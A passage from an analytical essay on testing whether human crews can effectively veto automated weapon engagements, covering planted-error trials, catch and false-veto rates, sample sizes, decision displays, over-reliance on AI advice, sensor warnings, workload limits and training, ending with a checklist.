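The most direct test of whether a veto is usable is to plant errors in realistic exercises and count how many the crew stops in time. Counting vetoes in normal service reveals much less, because a crew that almost never vetoes may have a machine that makes few errors or may not be checking it.

Suppose that two crews each see 1,000 proposed engagements and veto 10 of them:

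| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong engagements stopped | 9 | 5 |
| Right engagements stopped | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong engagements that go ahead | 1 | 95 |

Both crews have a veto rate of 1%, but Crew B lets through 95 times as many wrong engagements. A higher rate would also be ambiguous, since it could come from a careful crew with a poor machine or a nervous crew with a good one.

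### Three figures to measure

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong engagements that the crew stops, which is 90% for Crew A and 5% for Crew B. The *false veto rate* is the share of right engagements that the crew stops, which is about 0.1% for Crew A and 0.6% for Crew B. These two rates are c and f, respectively, in the earlier formula for when a veto helps. The *on-time rate* is the share of attempted vetoes that take effect within the veto window.

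The on-time rate helps show what needs fixing. If a crew tries to veto 80 of 100 wrong engagements and 60 of the commands arrive in time, its catch rate is 60% and its on-time rate is 75%. The crew needs better information or training to catch the 20 engagements it didn't question, and a faster display or command link to get the 20 late vetoes through in time. A high on-time rate can be misleading, because a crew that gives up whenever time is short never sends a late veto.

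Average latency also doesn't show how many vetoes arrive too late. The operator in the first section's example took 11 seconds and had a 12-second window. If 11 seconds is that operator's average, and the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three seconds, about 37% of vetoes will arrive too late.

The catch rate needn't be very high for a veto to do more good than harm. If 40 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as a missed attack, a crew that vetoes 5% of the right proposals has to catch only about 12% of the wrong ones. But a government that relies on the veto to make wrongful shots very rare needs a much higher catch rate, and demonstrating one takes a long test.

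### How many planted errors a test needs

If a crew misses a share m of planted errors, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 errors, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A crew that missed 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so testers who see one can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit after a perfect score is about 3 / n:

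| Planted errors, with none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the crew misses a single planted error, showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes 473 trials instead of about 300. Showing that a veto is poor takes far fewer trials. If a crew misses 12 of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate is probably between 23% and 59%.

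The test must also include real threats, or a crew could get a perfect score by vetoing everything. Showing that the false veto rate is below 1% takes about 300 more trials in which the engagement is correct and the crew doesn't veto it.

### Making the test resemble a real watch

The 3 / n rule applies only to errors like the planted ones. A crew that catches 300 friendly aircraft with broken IFF sets may still miss a false track caused by interference. Testers could instead plant 60 errors of each of five kinds, but a perfect score would then show only that the miss rate for each kind is below 5%.

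Spreading the test over many crews has a similar drawback. If 30 crews face ten errors each and catch them all, the average miss rate is probably below 1%, but ten errors are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 26% for any one crew.

Planting the errors too close together would make the test unrealistically easy, because crews would have no time to get bored. Three hundred errors in one eight-hour watch would come every 96 seconds. At two errors per watch, the same test would take 150 watches, or 15 for each of ten crews. If testers want 4% of proposals to be wrong, as in the example above, they need 7,500 proposals in total.

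Crews who know they are being tested will probably look harder for mistakes. Testers could measure this effect by comparing announced and unannounced trials. But a crew that gets used to unannounced trials may dismiss a real attack as another exercise. During a trial, the tested crew's weapons should be unable to fire, and another unit should cover the area.

Test results can also go out of date. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes, and the same should apply to these tests. A 150-watch test would be hard to repeat for each new model under the Pentagon's 30-day deployment target.

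### Displays that show reasons against a shot

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

The US Navy tried both in Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme it began after the attack on the Stark and the Vincennes shootdown. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) point out in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the Stark's captain made the opposite mistake from the Vincennes's captain, holding fire on an aircraft he did not consider a threat. Making crews more reluctant to shoot would not have helped the Stark.

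Altitude mattered so much on the Vincennes because crews generally treat an aircraft below 10,000 feet as more of a potential threat and one above 20,000 feet as no threat, while those in between are hard to classify. The airliner was between those altitudes when the Vincennes fired, but false reports put it below 10,000 feet.

The crew's errors were not unusual. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced teams in earlier tests recalled climbing aircraft as descending, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and linked past events to the wrong track.

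Their prototype display plotted each track's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming it is armed, which a friendly pilot could fly over to check.

Eight expert teams each ran two simulated scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late in it. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats.

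The experiment shows that a better display can help a crew notice danger sooner, but not how many seconds the display saved or whether it prevented wrongful shots. Morrison and colleagues also could not separate the effects of the individual panels. The officers rated the for-and-against panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but these ratings are opinions rather than a count of mistakes.

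They found the panel most helpful when the evidence conflicted and they had time to read it. Reading a 40-word list at four words a second takes ten seconds, most of a 12-second window. An arrow that shows whether an aircraft is climbing can be read at a glance.

Later research on AI advice supports keeping the reasons short. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. The best reasons to show against firing are therefore ones the crew can check immediately, such as "climbing" or "inside an airline route".

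### Judging before seeing the advice

Making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on it, but may take longer than a short veto window allows. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants followed sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

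The table shows the results under time pressure in the first experiment, which had 159 participants in all:

| | Advice first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 39 s | 56 s |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best | 56% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 75% |

Judging first took 17 seconds longer. A second experiment with 316 people also found less over-reliance and slower answers under time pressure, but no significant gain in accuracy. One possible reason is that people who have already worked out an answer pay less attention to both good and bad advice.

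The extra 17 seconds would not apply directly to a simpler judgment about a track. But if that judgment took longer by the same proportion, the seven seconds in the earlier example would become ten. The operator's total latency would rise from 11 seconds to 14, which is too long for the 12-second window but fits easily into the 53-second one. A quicker version would hide the machine's label and ask for the operator's view while the radar is still building the track, although that view would rest on less information.

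Judging first doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research, asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A crew that has to explain why the AI might be wrong about every routine track may start giving stock answers.

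Swaroop and colleagues' results also suggest a way to choose operators. Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. When participants were split into two groups by how much they over-relied, only the group that over-relied less was more accurate with the AI than either people or the AI alone. A short test with planted errors might therefore help identify people suited to holding a veto, without adding any time to an engagement.

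### Warnings about failed sensors

A warning that a sensor has failed can change what the crew should believe about a track. Suppose half of unidentified tracks are friendly and half are hostile, a working IFF system gets answers from 95% of friendly aircraft, and hostile aircraft never answer. A track that gives no answer is then about 95% likely to be hostile. If the ship's IFF has failed, no aircraft answers, and the chance stays at 50%.

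The Gettysburg's watch team didn't know about the ship's IFF failure, so it had no reason to make this correction. The warning barely delays the veto if it comes before the target appears. It could also appear on each track as "IFF not working" in place of "no reply", so an operator doesn't have to remember the fault.

No experiment described here measures how much such a warning would improve a missile crew's catch rate, but research on chatbots offers some indirect support. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people are less likely to rely on wrong answers that contain phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording.

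People can also ignore warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Frequent false warnings would probably make people more likely to ignore real ones, and a crew that distrusts a working IFF system loses one of its best ways to recognise friendly aircraft.

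The crew also needs to know what the weapon will do if they don't respond. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that the Army replaced the Patriot crews' practice of leaving launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This makes the default clear, but the battery can't fire until someone has judged the track.

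### Limits on load

In the earlier raid of four missiles, one operator had time to judge only three. Limiting an operator to three missiles would protect the time available for each, without adding delay. The fourth would need another operator or a default chosen in advance.

Software can easily exceed such limits. ExecutiveGov reports that in DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment, AI produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. An officer reviewing every solution in that hour would have had less than 0.6 seconds for each. Showing only two or three options per problem would leave more time to check each one, but the officer would then depend on how the software chose them.

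Public sources don't show how much limiting the number of tracks a missile crew handles at once would raise the share of errors it catches. Testers could measure this by planting the same errors while crews handled one, three and five tracks.

### Training for the machine's mistakes

Training can make officers better at finding evidence against their first impression. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (1998), Cohen, Freeman and Thompson tested a TADMUS course that taught officers to build a story around an assessment, look for facts that didn't fit and consider other explanations. In one exercise, officers imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and had to explain how that could be.

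They describe a real case in which this kind of thinking helped. An aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF. Only its slow speed seemed inconsistent with an attack. The officer responsible for air defence tried several explanations for the speed, found none convincing and held fire. When he warned the aircraft with the ship's fire control radar, it switched on its IFF and identified itself as friendly.

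| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 untrained | 35, tested before and after |
| Conflicting evidence found | 1.4 items against 0.9 | 2.6 items, up from 1.6 |
| Agreement with an expert in one scenario | 77% against 43% | 81%, up from 60% |
| Agreement in the other scenario | No change | No change |

The gains in the first study are impressive for only 90 minutes of training, but the expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. The tests also show only that officers could find conflicting evidence when the researchers paused each scenario and asked for it, not whether they would look for it on their own in the seconds before a shot.

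Other studies are encouraging. *The effects of critical thinking instruction* (2010) found that people who received this instruction made better decisions than people who did the same command exercises without it, including on problems they had not practised. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that the training did not lower Army officers' confidence in their evaluations.

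The crystal ball exercise takes a few minutes, far longer than most veto windows, but after about half an hour of practice trainees began to consider exceptions without it. The course also taught officers to act at once unless delay was acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation was unusual. A seven-second window may only leave time for a habit learned beforehand.

Operators who think critically still need practice with a machine that fails. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include "unbriefed surprises". His team later built a trial course with expert instructors and repeated, purposeful practice. He reports positive results but gives no figures. The Army became more willing to buy the training equipment, he says, but did little to adopt the teaching method.

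Such exercises should still include many correct alarms. A crew that trains with a machine that is wrong half the time may veto too many good shots from one that is wrong 4% of the time.

Combining better displays with training makes sense, but the combination is hard to test. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a planned experiment in which eight teams would have both the displays and the training, eight would have neither, and each team would run four scenarios. Even if every scenario included a wrongful shot and the teams with both prevented all 32, this would show only that they fail to prevent fewer than about 9% of such shots. The researchers also had trouble getting observers to agree on how well teams had performed, which is a good reason to count the planted errors that teams stop in time.

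### A checklist for a usable veto

A veto over individual shots is probably usable if the answer to all of these questions is yes. For a weapon such as Phalanx, which leaves too little time to veto individual shots, a commander can ask similar questions about the decision to turn on automatic mode.

1. At the highest expected workload, do nearly all vetoes take effect inside the shortest expected window?
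2. Does the operator have information about the target that the system did not use?
3. Can the operator see the current mode, the default on silence and any failed sensor before a target appears?
4. Can the person who spots a mistake stop the shot without asking anyone else?
5. If there are more targets than the crew can judge, has someone chosen a default for the rest?
6. Have crews faced enough unannounced errors, of each likely kind, to support the claimed catch rate?
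7. Do the catch rate and false veto rate show that the veto prevents more harm than it causes?
8. Has anyone repeated the test since the last major change to the software, the training or the rules?
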